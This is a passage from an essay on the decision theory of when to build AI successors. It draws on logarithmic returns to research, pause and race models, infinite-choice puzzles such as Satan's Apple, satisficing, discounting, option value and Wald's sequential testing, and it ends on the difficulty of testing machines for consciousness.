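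The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a general argument for expecting the returns to research to tail off slowly. Suppose a research field is a collection of separate problems, some taking a week and some a century, with about as many needing between one and ten units of effort as between ten and a hundred. Suppose also that the hard problems are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, each batch brings about the same benefit as the last but takes ten times as much work, so every doubling of total effort brings roughly the same gain. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns, and finds that it roughly holds even when researchers pick the best problems first, or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once.

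To apply this to transition risk, suppose that AI safety has already had ten years of work, and that each doubling of the total removes one percentage point of a 10 per cent risk. The first point takes ten years of waiting, the second takes twenty, and the tenth takes more than five thousand. If *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is only about six years. If *h* is one in a million, the best wait is more than ten thousand years, because even the last point is worth waiting for, and the wait ends when no risk is left. Nobody should take the final millennia of that calculation literally. Cotton-Barratt warns that the law can fail near the beginning and the end of a field, and it also fails where one discovery matters far more than all the others. AI alignment might be such a field, in which case risk would stay high for years and then drop suddenly.

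*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a more optimistic assumption. It estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Returns on each researcher's work may diminish, but the field is growing and its experiments become more relevant as AI systems come to resemble the ones that matter. The paper guesses that these effects cancel out, so the risk falls at a constant rate. It puts the yearly state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 per cent, some 300 times smaller than the yearly reduction from alignment research. It concludes that, if this were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

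That is true, but the longest delay humanity could accept is much longer than the best one. If AI risk falls in a straight line from 50 per cent and reaches zero after 50 years, the marginal rule gives a best wait of 50 years for any *h* below 1 per cent a year. The other 950 years would not reduce AI risk any further. The essay itself backs away from the long delay once it adds the risk from engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies, which is about 8 per cent over the century on Ord's estimates. It in effect applies the marginal rule when it predicts that, because alignment research has diminishing returns, the yearly danger from such technologies will at some point exceed the yearly gain in AI safety.

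### Risk that no work removes

Some of the transition risk may be permanent, because perhaps no test can rule out every hidden flaw in a mind more capable than the testers. The last row of the first table covers this case, with risk falling steadily from 10 per cent towards a floor of 5 per cent.

The best waits get slightly shorter when some of the risk cannot be removed, because only the removable part gives a reason to wait, and that part is now half as large. The limit on any worthwhile wait also falls, from 105 to 54 years when *h* is 0.1 per cent. In that column, humanity would be right, on the model's terms, to build after 17 years and accept a risk of almost 6 per cent.

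Many people would prefer a rule that sets an acceptable level of risk, such as waiting until the danger is below 1 per cent. Such a rule works very differently from the marginal rule. If the risk can never fall below 5 per cent, it means waiting for ever, though perhaps nobody who proposed it intended that.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a related problem, a legal ceiling on the monthly danger from AI. In the paper's scenario, which takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the most advanced system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. To comply, researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With every available computer chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so complying takes at least 17 months. If research were a tenth as productive,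 complying would take at least 14 years, and if research achieved nothing, the wait would never end. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so a regulator has to write the rule without knowing how long compliance will take.

So caution can turn into "never" without any mistake about large numbers, if we set a fixed safety standard that the technology can't meet. Under the marginal rule, we avoid this outcome by accepting whatever risk is left once further waiting would lose more than it gains. But this assumes, without argument, that we should accept a 5 per cent chance of losing everything merely because we can't get it lower.

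### When the assumptions fail

The limit on waiting depends on *h* staying above some minimum. If humanity could make itself steadily safer, so that its total future risk of extinction stayed below about one in ten, the limit for a 10 per cent transition risk would disappear, and there might be no best date for the transition. Cosmic expansion keeps *h* above zero, but only if people can't settle other galaxies without successors.

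Humanity also can't lower *h* simply by halting all technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a stagnant world still carries risk once any dangerous technology exists, though earlier studies often treated it as perfectly safe. Further progress can lower the danger by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society that wanted to delay AI successors for a long time would therefore do better to hold back those systems than to stop research in general.

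In practice *h* may well rise, because AI systems just short of successors are themselves dangerous. Gan models this in a scenario covering the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that beats the best human experts at almost everything. The scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. During a pause, safety research lowers the danger of every later system, but people still face the danger of the system they already have. To test whether a further month of delay is worthwhile, Gan uses a version of Binder's test, multiplying what the month's research contributes by the danger still ahead and then subtracting the danger from the existing system during that month.

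At the start of the 18 months, a pause is very valuable because a month of research at the usual level removes about 8 per cent of all later danger, and pausing is nearly harmless. By month 16, another month of pause does more harm than good, because little later danger remains for research to reduce and the current system is now a serious threat on its own. In the scenario's last days, a month's pause would carry a more than 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. So *h* depends on where humanity stops as well as on how long it waits, and a halt called late, with near-successors already running in thousands of data centres, could stop being useful almost as soon as it began to help.

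An early pause isn't best under every assumption, however. If stronger systems made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early on became obsolete, the best time to begin a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario would be just after month nine. The chance of catastrophe would then be modestly lower, at 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the pause began at once.

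The table also assumed that we know how quickly risk will fall. Suppose instead that it falls at a steady but unknown rate. The possible rates average 10 per cent a year, with low rates more likely than high ones (an exponential distribution). Averaging the risk over all of them gives exactly the slowing fall, 0.1/(1 + *t*/10). This uncertainty alone lengthens the best wait from 177 years to 70,700 when cosmic loss is the only downside of waiting.

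The extra 70,000 years come almost entirely from unlikely cases in which research hardly progresses, and they apply only to someone who has to fix the date in advance. Anyone who could watch the research would soon find out whether it was going well, and would stop waiting much earlier if it was. Bostrom argues that once tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, we should choose a policy that responds to evidence rather than a single launch date.

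Binder also treated all successes as equally good. Suppose that successors built in haste would realise only a tenth of what was possible, and that waiting could raise this to the full amount. The expected value of building today is then 9 per cent of the best future instead of 90. With *h* at 0.1 per cent, the longest wait that could be worthwhile rises from 105 years to about 2,400. The best wait again depends more on the pace of improvement than on the amount at stake. If the shortfall in quality shrinks at the same 10 per cent a year as the risk, the best wait rises only from 23 years to 46.

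Failures also vary in how bad they are, which can overturn Binder's conclusion that humanity should build eventually. The model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering machines. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, and the risk falls steadily, the best wait becomes 30 years instead of 23. If failure would be twenty times as bad as success would be good, and the risk can't go below 5 per cent, building has a negative expected value on every date, so the right answer is never to build. This sort of calculation gives "never" only when failure is that bad and some risk always remains, and the astronomical waste argument includes neither condition.

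Finally, risk could start rising again during a delay, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper while development waits, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ safety researchers, and agreement among them will be harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. If we could see such a rise coming, it might be right to build before it, even though the risk would still be well above what patient research could have achieved in a world without this pressure.

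Uneven progress can also mislead someone who applies the marginal rule year by year. After a few years without progress, waiting might seem no longer worthwhile, just before a breakthrough that would have justified those years many times over. Bostrom, for instance, expects rapid safety gains in the first weeks or months after researchers can study an actual advanced system, then slower progress for some years, then very little. Binder noted that the rule finds only a local peak. Finding the best date overall requires comparing whole schedules. The limit on waiting avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on how risk changes over time.

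### Why self-interested actors stop sooner

An impartial decision-maker can use the marginal rule to decide when to build. A person, company or government that cares mainly about its own survival can use it too, but with a higher *h*, because each is much easier to destroy than humanity as a whole.

Binder gave the example of a government under threat of nuclear war. Suppose its leaders put the chance of its destruction at 1 per cent a year, while the risk to humanity is 0.1 per cent a year. If the transition risk falls steadily, humanity should wait until it reaches about 1 per cent, but the government would build at about 9 per cent. Starting from a transition risk of 10 per cent, the government would wait one year, whereas humanity should wait 23.

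Publishing safety research can therefore make catastrophe more likely. Suppose a published technique cuts the transition risk from 12 to 8 per cent, which is low enough for the government to be willing to act. If the government would otherwise have left the job to someone more patient, who would have waited for 1 per cent, the transition now happens at a higher risk. Binder called this a risk compensation effect. It is a reason to ask who will use a safety technique, but a poor reason to keep all such techniques secret, since the government in the example would presumably have reached 9 per cent on its own before long.

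Competition shortens the wait further. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. Starting from the same 18-month scenario, the racing companies face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all move at the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

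In Gan's baseline, the prize for getting there first accounts for more than nine-tenths of the safety gain that a racing company demands before it will accept another month of delay. Impatience and the shared danger account for the rest. This split is little evidence about real companies, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the modelled companies race at the assumed speed. But it is plausible that competition makes companies less willing to wait, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise concludes that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

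One company can't fix this by slowing down on its own. If it adopts the common pace in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Complete openness would work better in principle, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, companies keep some research secret, and foreign rivals read whatever they publish.

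Even the common rule falls short of what an impartial decision-maker would choose, because it serves the companies' interests and leaves out losses to everyone else. It also discounts the companies' future gains by 0.25 per cent a month, or about 3 per cent a year. In the marginal rule, a discount rate has the same effect as *h*, and this one is thirty times the rate Binder used for humanity.

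## When no stopping date is best

Each best waiting time in the last section exists because the yearly loss *h* never shrinks toward zero. If humanity instead makes itself safer while it waits, so that the yearly loss keeps shrinking, the gains from safety research might always exceed the losses. The worry about endless delay would then be formally right, because for any date we chose for building AI successors, a later one would be better.

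### An example

Let the chance of success after *t* years of waiting be

1 − 0.1/(1 + *t*)

which starts at 90 per cent and climbs towards certainty. Let the share of the future's value that remains be

1 − 0.05*t*/(1 + *t*)

which starts at 1 and sinks towards 0.95. As before, the expected value of building in year *t* is the product of the two. Never building is worth 0.

| Years waited | Chance of success | Share remaining | Expected value |
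|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 0.9263 |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 0.9408 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 95.5% | 0.9459 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 95.05% | 0.9496 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 95.005% | 0.94996 |
| Never | – | – | 0 |

The expected value rises towards 0.95 without reaching it. After the first few years the shortfall is about 0.045/(1 + *t*), so waiting ten times as long removes about nine-tenths of it. Another year always raises the chance of success by about twice the proportion of value lost by waiting, so under the marginal rule stopping is never justified, even though waiting for ever yields nothing.

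*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on decision theory, has a name for this feature in its subtitle, *discontinuity at infinity*. Each choice in a sequence is better than the last, but the "limit choice" they converge on is worth much less than the value they approach. Here the values of the choices approach 0.95, but the limit choice is worth 0.

No stopping date is best when two conditions hold. First, the total loss from waiting has to be bounded, so that some fixed share of the future survives however long we wait. Second, the gains from waiting longer have to keep exceeding the losses. If safety research finished on some date and left nothing more to gain, any further loss would make that date better than every later one.

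For there to be no best stopping date, the yearly loss must shrink fast enough. In the example it starts at 5 per cent and falls roughly with the square of the time elapsed. If it started at 5 per cent but fell only in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*), half the value would be gone after a million years, and eventually all of it would be lost. With safety improving as before, the best time to build would then be thirteen months from now.

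### Wine, trusts, cake and apples

The philosopher John Pollock gave the puzzle its simplest form in 1983. He imagined an EverBetter Wine that improves for ever instead of eventually going bad (Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013, reprints the passage). Whichever evening its owner picks to drink it, a later one would be better, but an owner who always waits never tastes it.

Landesman (1995) applied the problem to philanthropy in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* A trust earns interest, and there will still be people in need later, so whatever date the founder picks for spending the money, a later date would help more people. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor who tells the executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible, so they never spend it.

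Economists met a similar problem in the 1960s, when they asked how much a society should save if it gives later generations the same weight as its own. David Gale used the example of a cake that has to last for infinitely many days. If each extra bite in a day brings less pleasure than the one before, moving a crumb from a day with more cake to a day with less improves any unequal division. But an equal division gives each day nothing, so no division is best. Tjalling Koopmans showed that a best saving plan can still exist without discounting when the returns to capital diminish, because past a certain point more saving no longer supports more consumption.

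*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) is the fullest treatment of these puzzles. In one of its cases, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. As he comes out of Hell the next evening, God offers him the same bargain again. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven grows. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, he went wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

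Their harder case, Satan's Apple, removes that mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Satan invites her to think about piece 1 alone. If she takes finitely many of the others, she can add piece 1 without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes piece 1. Either way she gains by taking it, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) values the pieces at a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and expulsion at minus 10, so taking every piece leaves Eve nine units worse off than eating nothing.

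When Eve must decide on every piece at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails. It looks valid because the same reasoning works for finite choices. If your green trousers improve every outfit you can make from a finite wardrobe, you should wear them, because some outfit must be best and it must include them. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one, and then the proof fails. So even if taking each piece is better whatever else Eve does, it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. Likewise, even if a later date is better whichever date we start from, it doesn't follow that we should never build AI successors.

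### Quinn's self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a better-known puzzle that looks much the same. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the higher setting and the money (White, 2017). At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to have the device switched off.

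The man has a finite number of options, 1,001, and the problem is that his preferences run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. One response is that some of the steps must have made the pain worse, even though he couldn't tell at the time, since a thousand steps that changed nothing could hardly add up to agony.

The 0.90 to 0.95 example is different because each step is a real improvement and the preferences never form a cycle. Anyone who built in year 1,000 would be better off than if they had built at once, and would have no reason to want to undo the delay. Only someone who waits forever does badly. The AI case, in its formal version, is therefore like the wine and apple cases.

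In practice people could easily make the self-torturer's kind of mistake. In the last section, a constant loss of 0.1 per cent a year, which nobody would notice from one year to the next, reduced the expected value from 90 per cent to 37 per cent over a thousand-year wait. People who kept waiting for small gains in safety, and treated each year's loss as too small to matter, would end up with that result even though every step looked like an improvement. They could avoid this by counting the small losses. But in the 0.90 to 0.95 example we have already counted them, and waiting is still better every time.

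### Settling for good enough

The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough even though a better one is available. Critics usually object that it seems perverse to turn down an option you know is better when it requires no extra sacrifice. That objection has little force when there is no best option, because every possible choice is then worse than some other.

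In the example, we might accept any date that secures 99 per cent of the attainable 0.95. The first such date is a little less than four years away. Raising the standard to 99.9 per cent means waiting about 46 years, and raising it to 99.99 per cent means waiting about 470. Meacham adopts a similar rule, which permits any option whose expected value is within a tiny fraction of a unit of the lowest ceiling on expected value. If that fraction is a millionth, humanity waits about 45,000 years.

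Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you choose how many years to live, so long as the number is finite. If longer lives bring you ever closer to some maximum value, "pick a large number" is sensible, if vague, advice. If each year adds as much as the last, there is no maximum to approach. They think we can then only rank the choices, two years above one and three above two, without calling any of them rational. The AI example is like the first case, because its expected value can't exceed the value of a certain success today, so "pick a large number" applies there too.

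By Bostrom's reckoning, a single percentage point of the future is worth ten million years of delay. Someone moved by that comparison won't settle for 99 per cent after four years when waiting 46 would secure almost another full point, even after subtracting everything lost in the extra time. I think the satisficer has to admit that the threshold is arbitrary and that the size of the stakes pushes it up. Still, every threshold short of 100 per cent gives a finite date.

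A more awkward problem is that satisficing permits us to build in year four but also to wait until year five, which is better still. In year five it permits us to wait until year six. Since no date is ever too late to be acceptable, we could wait forever without making a choice the rule forbids.

Pollock's later work has the same difficulty here. In *Against Optimality*, he considered a robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. For any plan it considers, a better one uses the other office and adds a useful errand, such as recharging the battery. Since it would be absurd for the robot to adopt no plan, he inferred that looking for the best plan was the wrong aim. In *Thinking about Acting*, he recommended finding good plans and improving them as better ones come along. That works for the robot, which can add an errand and still deliver the document. With AI successors, however,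 the improvement is always a postponement, so if humanity planned to build them in year four and improved its plan whenever it could, it would still be postponing in year 4,000.

So a satisficer needs a stricter rule, such as "build on the first date that is good enough". When that date arrives, people following the rule have to pass up a real gain from waiting longer.

### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

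The natural way to do that is to choose a whole plan in advance and bind oneself to it. Quinn similarly advised the self-torturer to pick a reasonable stopping point and stick to it even when one more step looks attractive. Eve could commit to eating the first million pieces of apple and then have no further decisions to make.

Binding doesn't settle which plan she should choose. Committing to a million and one pieces would have been better than committing to a million, and there is no best commitment, just as there was no best selection. Humanity would likewise need both a standard of "good enough" to pick a year and binding to make sure that it acted when the year came.

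Eve may be unable to bind herself. If Satan then offers her the pieces one at a time, and she is sure that taking one won't affect what she does about the others, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take each piece, and so to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the rest and so should recommend taking piece 37. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute Eve's misfortune to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality.

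Meacham rejects this defence. He takes it to rest on the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He argues that this principle has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and should be abandoned. If he is right, Eve's expulsion counts against the theory that led to it.

Humanity is in a better position than Eve, whichever side is right, because building AI successors ends the series of choices. People who expect humanity to wait forever can therefore save nearly everything by building now, whereas refusing one piece won't save Eve if she will take infinitely many others.

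Suppose it is year ten and nobody can bind anyone. If people expect their descendants to build in some later year, they should wait, since every later year is better. If they expect that nobody will ever build, waiting is worth 0 and building is worth about 0.95, so they should build at once. This makes it hard to predict what a series of generations that reason this way will do. They can't all wait forever, because any generation that foresaw this would build. There also can't be a last year in which people would be willing to build, because people a year later would know that nobody after them would build, so they would be willing to build too. But if there is no last year, people in each year can count on someone later to build, so they all wait, which has already been ruled out.

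No prediction holds up, so perfect maximisers who know one another's reasoning can't settle on any pattern of behaviour. This is awkward for decision theory, but it means that clear-sighted people need not wait forever. They would do so only if they were mistaken about what later generations will do. The difficulty disappears if people will accept slightly less than the maximum. If every generation from year four onwards is content to forgo gains of less than 1 per cent, the first of them can build, and has no reason to regret it by its own standard.

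Meacham distinguishes two ways people can bind themselves to a plan. They may have an extra option that leads straight to the plan's outcome, or they may have the willpower to carry the plan out. A machine that would start building AI successors in year four, and that nobody could stop, would be an option of the first kind. It would be a terrible idea if people learned in year three that their safety work was flawed. Willpower is more flexible, but Meacham points out that it can't help someone who maximises expected value at every step. When year four comes, waiting until year five raises the value from 0.9408 to 0.9424, so a strict maximiser who expects to build in year five will wait rather than keep to the plan.

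### Discounting the future

Discounting gives a definite stopping date without any need for resolve. If we count value for less the later it comes, waiting brings a further loss that never fades, and in the example this loss eventually outweighs the shrinking gains at any constant discount rate. The best wait is about 16 months at 1 per cent a year, six years at 0.1 per cent, and about 217 years at one in a million.

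It is less dependable in other versions of the puzzle. *When Time Isn't Money*, an article on charitable foundations, criticises a calculation by authors from the consultancy McKinsey that assumed a 15 per cent return to society from grants and a 10 per cent return on investments. On those figures, a foundation should give away all its money immediately. If the return on grants were 9.9 per cent, the same arithmetic implies that it should keep investing and never make a grant. When both rates are constant, a tiny difference in either can change the answer from "now" to "never". The AI example avoids this problem only because its gains from waiting shrink towards zero.

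The larger objection is that discounting contradicts the total view, which made caution look so important by giving later lives full weight. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a life lived 10,000 years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today. A billion years of steady flourishing counts for about as much as a thousand undiscounted years, so one percentage point of safety is worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

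At a much smaller discount rate of one in a billion a year, a billion-year future keeps nearly two-thirds of its undiscounted value, and the best wait in the example is about 6,900 years. But it is hard to see what would justify that rate other than wanting to have an answer.

### Does the real case look like this?

The remaining response is to deny that we face such a choice. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* offers two versions of it. The trust might grow until it could solve all the world's problems, making further growth pointless. Or the universe might end, in which case there is a last date on which spending the money could help anyone. A finite list of years always contains a best one, so a firm deadline is enough to remove the puzzle.

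For AI successors, we don't need to invoke the end of the universe to rule out waiting forever. Cosmic expansion puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, and that yearly loss doesn't vanish on any timescale that matters. The total loss is bounded, because the 55 galaxies of the Local Group will always stay within reach. But waiting until only those were left would be worthwhile only if it multiplied the chance of success by more than 300 million, and a chance that starts at 90 per cent can rise by a factor of 1.11 at most.

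If we add this loss to the example, the best stopping date is after about 15,400 years, when the expected value is within six millionths of 0.95. Missing this date hardly matters, because any wait between about four years and 50 million years secures 99 per cent of the attainable value. A finite date is still best if we are uncertain about the cosmology. If there is a one in ten chance that expansion causes no loss, for example, waiting ever longer would preserve value only in that one case in ten.

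The figure of fifteen thousand years depends on every other danger fading as quickly as the example assumes. If natural hazards kept adding a risk of one in a million a year, the best wait would be about 217 years, the same as with a discount rate of that size. If humanity never got its yearly risk below 0.1 per cent, the best wait would be six years.

The example could still describe our situation if people settled other galaxies themselves while they put off building successors. Expansion would then take little or nothing from them. But a humanity that could spread across the universe, and keep itself safe for ever, would presumably have a future worth a good deal without successors, and the value of never building would no longer be 0. The assumptions that waiting is almost free and that never building is worthless are hard to hold together. One can make them compatible by supposing that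 simple probes claim the galaxies and leave them idle while people live modestly at home. Even then the stock of usable energy would run down. (A moving end date, as in Ord's case, wouldn't make waiting free either.)

The gains from waiting are at least as doubtful as the claim that waiting causes no losses. In the example, another year of research around year 15,000 lowers the transition risk by less than one part in two billion. No experiment could detect an improvement that small, so the people deciding whether to wait could not know it was there.

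## Waiting to learn whether successors would be worth having

In the models so far, waiting is worthwhile because research makes AI successors safer. Waiting can also help because a few years of study could show whether a design is excellent or worthless, even without improving it. Such knowledge matters most when the danger is that successors will flourish outwardly but lead worthless lives. An observer might never notice such a failure, and anyone who did might be unable to stop it.

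If we can't undo the decision to build successors and don't know whether they would be worth having, waiting until we know seems natural. Economists and statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1940s. Their work supports waiting for information, but it also shows when to stop waiting.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. For $800 a firm can build a factory that will make one widget a year for ever, at no further expense. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent the expected income is worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected profit of $300. But the firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has gone up, which gives it an even chance of an $850 profit. That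 chance is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait, although building at once looks profitable.

The extra $86 is the value of keeping the option open, which arises because the firm can't get its money back once it has built and will know more in a year. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake, and the firm should build today. Even at $800, it should build today if its only other choice were never to build.

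Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, had published a similar idea in 1974, when they asked whether to develop land that could never be restored. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later showed that this work and the investment theory of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck come to the same thing. Let *B*(build, *θ*) and *B*(leave, *θ*) be the later value of each choice, where *θ* stands for whatever we don't yet know. The option value is

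E[max{*B*(build, *θ*), *B*(leave, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(build, *θ*)], E[*B*(leave, *θ*)]}

where E means the expected value. In the first term we learn *θ* and then take the better choice. In the second we have to choose on the averages. The first term can't be smaller, because someone who learns *θ* is free to ignore it, and the two are equal when nothing we could learn would change the choice. None of this depends on disliking risk. Fisher also points out that a decision-maker who will learn nothing gains nothing by postponing.

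The formula implies, oddly, that finding out whether AI successors would be worth having can have no value. Suppose that a good design is worth 1, a worthless design and never building are both worth 0, and our design has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless. Finding out first then adds nothing, because we have no better option if the design is worthless. If never building were worth 0.2, finding out first would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.92. Information is worth much more if we can replace a bad design with a better one, or if bad successors would be worse than none.

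The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, applies the same reasoning to a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while waiting keeps both options open, so waiting can be better. Waiting is also better than promising never to clear the forest, as long as clearing it might turn out to be the better choice. Option value therefore counts against permanently giving up AI successors as well as against building them now.

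Irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest, for example, may grow back in a different form. A few successors running on closely watched computers would commit humanity to much less than successors that ran the economy, although switching off minds that can enjoy life would itself be a serious matter. Delay can also be irreversible. A country that puts off cutting its emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but accepts warming it can't reverse. While humanity studies a design, galaxies move out of reach, and a war could end the study.

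Economists have rarely measured the size of option values in environmental decisions. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which the option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

### When to stop testing

The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across the problem of how much evidence to collect while working as analysts for the US government during the Second World War. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved it by deciding after each observation whether to take another, instead of fixing the number in advance. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the general case, in which one can act at any stage or gather more information, and both gathering information and acting wrongly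 bring losses.

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the rule that one should take another observation only if doing so has a lower expected loss than deciding now. The expected loss from taking another observation assumes that one continues as well as possible afterward, and it includes whatever is lost by making the observations.

People who follow this rule usually stop well short of certainty. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* gives an example with two hypotheses, where the penalty is 25 for a wrong decision and 1.25 for each observation. The best plan is to keep observing while the probability of the second hypothesis is between about 26 and 79 per cent. In 500 simulations, this plan took fewer than three observations on average and gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty for each observation led to fewer observations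 and more mistakes. When that penalty is 12.5, half the penalty for a mistake, the best plan is to decide without observing anything.

Suppose that a design for AI successors has a 90 per cent chance of being good, and that we have a test which nine in ten good designs pass and nine in ten worthless ones fail. Running the test uses up 1 per cent of the future's value, and so does producing a replacement design. We would launch the replacement untested, and it would also have a 90 per cent chance of being good.

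Building at once is worth 0.90. If we test first, there are four possible results:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good design | 81% | 9% |
| Worthless design | 1% | 9% |

After a pass, we build. A failure leaves only an even chance that the design is good, so we switch to the replacement, which is worth 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891. The whole plan is worth

0.99 × (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.891) ≈ 0.96

so the test easily repays its cost.

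After a pass, the chance that the design is good is 81 in 82, or 98.8 per cent. A second test would be a waste, because it couldn't change our decision. If the design failed, the two results would cancel out and our confidence would return to 90 per cent. We would still build the original design, since the replacement's chance of being good is only 89.1 per cent.

A third test could change the decision, because a design that passed once and then failed twice would have only even odds of producing successors worth having. But this is unlikely. A plan to test again, and to keep testing if the design failed, would be worth about 0.985, less than the 0.988 from building after the first pass. We should therefore build after the first pass, even though there is about a 1 in 82 chance that the successors are worthless.

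The starting figure of 90 per cent is invented, and people would disagree about the real one. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) studies experiments using minimax regret, a standard that needs no starting probability. This standard favours the plan whose worst possible shortfall, compared with the best choice, is smallest. It still takes into account the downside of gathering evidence.

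### Can testing go on for ever?

Wald proved a limit on long testing that holds for any kind of evidence, provided that the observations are independent and each uses up the same amount of value. Let *c* be that amount and *W* the most that a wrong decision could lose. Under the best plan, the chance of making at least *m* observations is at most *W*/(*cm*). This is because deciding at once would lose at most *W*, so a plan whose observations use up more than *W* on average can't be the best. If the whole future is at stake and each test uses up 1 per cent of it, the best plan has at most a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 tests.

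The actual number is usually far smaller. In one of Wald's examples, someone has to decide which way a coin is biased. A serious mistake counts as a loss of 1 and each toss as a loss of 0.004, and the best plan never needs more than 19 tosses.

If the loss from waiting is very small, tests are cheap and we can afford more of them. Suppose that each test takes ten years, that producing a new design also takes ten, and that we can test replacements as well. The best plan is to discard a design once it has failed more often than it has passed, and to build once its passes exceed its failures by a certain number. That number depends on *h*, the share of the future's value lost in a year of waiting:

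| *h* | Lead of passes over failures | Average wait | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1 | 14 years | 1 in 82 |
| One in a million | 5 | 65 years | 1 in 530,000 |
| One in five billion | 8 | about 100 years | 1 in 390 million |

The yearly loss in the last row is five million times smaller than in the first, but the average wait is only about seven times longer. Each extra pass cuts the remaining risk to about a ninth, so even a very patient humanity soon reaches a point where reducing the risk further isn't worth the wait.

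These results hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If one in ten worthless designs would pass every test we could devise, the remaining risk would never fall below about 1 in 91, however many tests the design passed. To lower it further, researchers would need a different kind of test.

*Optimal Stopping and Applications* includes an exercise about a proofreader who pays for each reading of a manuscript and for each misprint that reaches the printer. At some point another reading would probably find too few misprints to justify its price, even if some remain. A company faces the same problem in deciding when to stop looking for bugs and release its software. Unlike a misprint, though, a successor with no inner life might be impossible for anyone to recognise.

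### Testing for consciousness

To establish that a test is 90 per cent accurate, someone has to try it on cases where the answer is known. Engineers can do this for some dangerous behaviours by planting a flaw in a system and checking whether the test finds it. Nobody can check a test for consciousness this way, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious.

We learn about other people's experiences largely from what they tell us. Such reports are much weaker evidence when they come from a language model. It learns from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Training can also teach it to deny having feelings, and those denials would be no better as evidence.

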